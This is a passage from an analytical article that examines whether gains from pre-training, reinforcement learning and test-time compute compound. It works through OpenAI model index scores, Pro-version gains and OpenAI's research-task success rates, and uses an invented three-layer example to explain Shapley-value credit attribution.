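| OpenAI only, o1 to GPT-5.2 | December 2024 to December 2025 | 11 |
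| OpenAI only, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2025 to July 2026 | 13 or 14 |

The rate of 19 comes from four models in four months. The rate of 10 covers a longer period, including almost three months in which no model in the data beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The comparison within OpenAI is fairer, because the loss series covers only OpenAI's models. That comparison shows a modest increase, but the uncertainty in the two models' scores alone is about 6 points a year either way.

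Epoch AI's data also end before GPT-6 Astra, so they miss the steepest part of the fall in loss. OpenAI has since calculated its own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on this version than on the original. Even without that problem, the difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year amounts to less than 3 points over 14 months, whereas Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record holder in October 2026 is 9 points wide, from 163 to 172.

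A clear acceleration would not prove that the gains compound. Suppose RL and test-time compute together raise the index by 11 points a year, and better pre-training alone adds 3. If the gains simply add, improving all three would raise the index by 14 points a year, so compounding would require a rise of more than 14.

Progress could also speed up because AI-assisted research or faster-growing inputs let developers improve each layer faster, even if no layer makes the others more valuable. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

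### Two closer comparisons

Comparing four OpenAI models comes close to the four-score test described at the start. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, and GPT-5.5, which had it, had about the same loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a similar pair with a higher loss.

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | GPT-4: 126.2 | GPT-5.2: 153.3 | 27 |
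| Lower loss | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 | 21 |

On the index, the stronger base models gained less. Replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o, which had more modern post-training, cuts the first gain to 24 points, still above the second gain of 21. The errors in the four scores are too large, and the models differ in too many other ways, to conclude that the layers partly substitute for each other. The comparison shows no sign that the gains compound when measured in odds.

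On a hard test, the same four scores can still translate into a larger percentage-point gain for the stronger base model. With an invented difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, reasoning training would add 15 percentage points to the weaker base model's result and 21 to the stronger one's.

A second comparison points the other way. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which use more test-time compute per task.

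| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Newer models gain more from the Pro setting, which agrees with AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large token budgets in cybersecurity. This would be evidence of compounding even on a demanding scale, since each index point represents a change in the odds of success. But each gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and OpenAI may have increased the extra compute with each generation.

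Both comparisons are also limited because the index sums up each model in one number, although models have different strengths. Its units depend on the assumed S-curve, so ten points near 130 and ten points near 160 may not represent equal progress. Scores are also less certain near the top of the scale, with a 90% range of more than 6 points for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 3 for o1. The index is better suited to detecting a large, lasting change in the rate of progress. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months.

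### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' actual work without help, whereas benchmarks use tasks prepared for testing.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

These figures measure all the layers together. Between March and October, OpenAI introduced models with lower base-model loss and further post-training, and its researchers used far more test-time compute. In October alone, the median researcher's daily agent use rose 62%, to $2,400 at list prices. More spending doesn't necessarily mean more tokens per task, since researchers may be handing over more tasks. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

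OpenAI warns, according to iXBT, that the tasks may have changed too, which could shift the overall success rate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a workload consisted only of these two types and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might equally have given better agents harder work, in which case the figures understate the progress.

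TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

OpenAI could save the tasks from March and run both the old and new models on them, each with the old and new token budgets. That would separate the effect of better models from that of more test-time compute, though it wouldn't separate the effect of pre-training from that of RL.

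Estimates of agents' ability are also much lower on real research than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting index scores into time horizons gives roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring well-defined tasks that can be checked mechanically. RL also favours such tasks, so it may account for a larger share of the gains on benchmarks than in ordinary research.

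### Why the shares depend on the order

When layers interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which you count them, as in Ord's split between RL and longer reasoning. A third layer adds more possible orders. In an invented example, a developer starts with a system that solves 10% of a set of problems and can then improve its pre-training, RL and test-time compute.

| Improved layers | Score |
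|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Pre-training only | 16% |
| RL only | 14% |
| Test-time compute only | 12% |
| Pre-training and RL | 30% |
| Pre-training and test-time compute | 18% |
| RL and test-time compute | 26% |
| All three | 60% |

The total gain is 50 points, but the gains from each layer alone add up to only 12. The other 38 points come from combining layers, and the gain from each combination is credited to the layer that completes it. The three layers can be added in six orders.

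| Order of improvement | Pre-training | RL | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, RL, test-time | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Pre-training, test-time, RL | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| RL, pre-training, test-time | 16 | 4 | 30 |
| RL, test-time, pre-training | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| Test-time, pre-training, RL | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Test-time, RL, pre-training | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| Average | 17 | 20 | 13 |

RL is credited with 4 points when the layers are added in some orders and 42 in others, although the final system is the same. Developers scaled pre-training first, so a chronological account tends to credit later layers with gains that also needed a good base model.

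Game theorists call the averages in the last row Shapley values. They add up to 50 and treat every order equally, which makes them a reasonable way to divide credit. But they are a convention for sharing the joint gains and don't show what any layer would achieve alone.

The choice of scale alone can also make an improvement's credit depend on the order in which improvements are added. Suppose each of three improvements triples the odds of success, whatever else has changed. Starting from 10%, the score rises to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. The first improvement gets credit for 15 percentage points and the others for 25 each, although all three are equally effective. If credit is instead measured by the factor by which each improvement multiplies the odds, all three get the same credit in any order.

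Calculating each layer's share of the progress requires all eight scores, and most of them aren't public. For example, nobody has published results for a 2026 base model with 2023 post-training, or for GPT-4 with the RL that OpenAI used on GPT-5.2. A developer deciding what to fund next can do without the shares if it knows how much a further improvement in each layer would add to its current system and what that improvement would cost.
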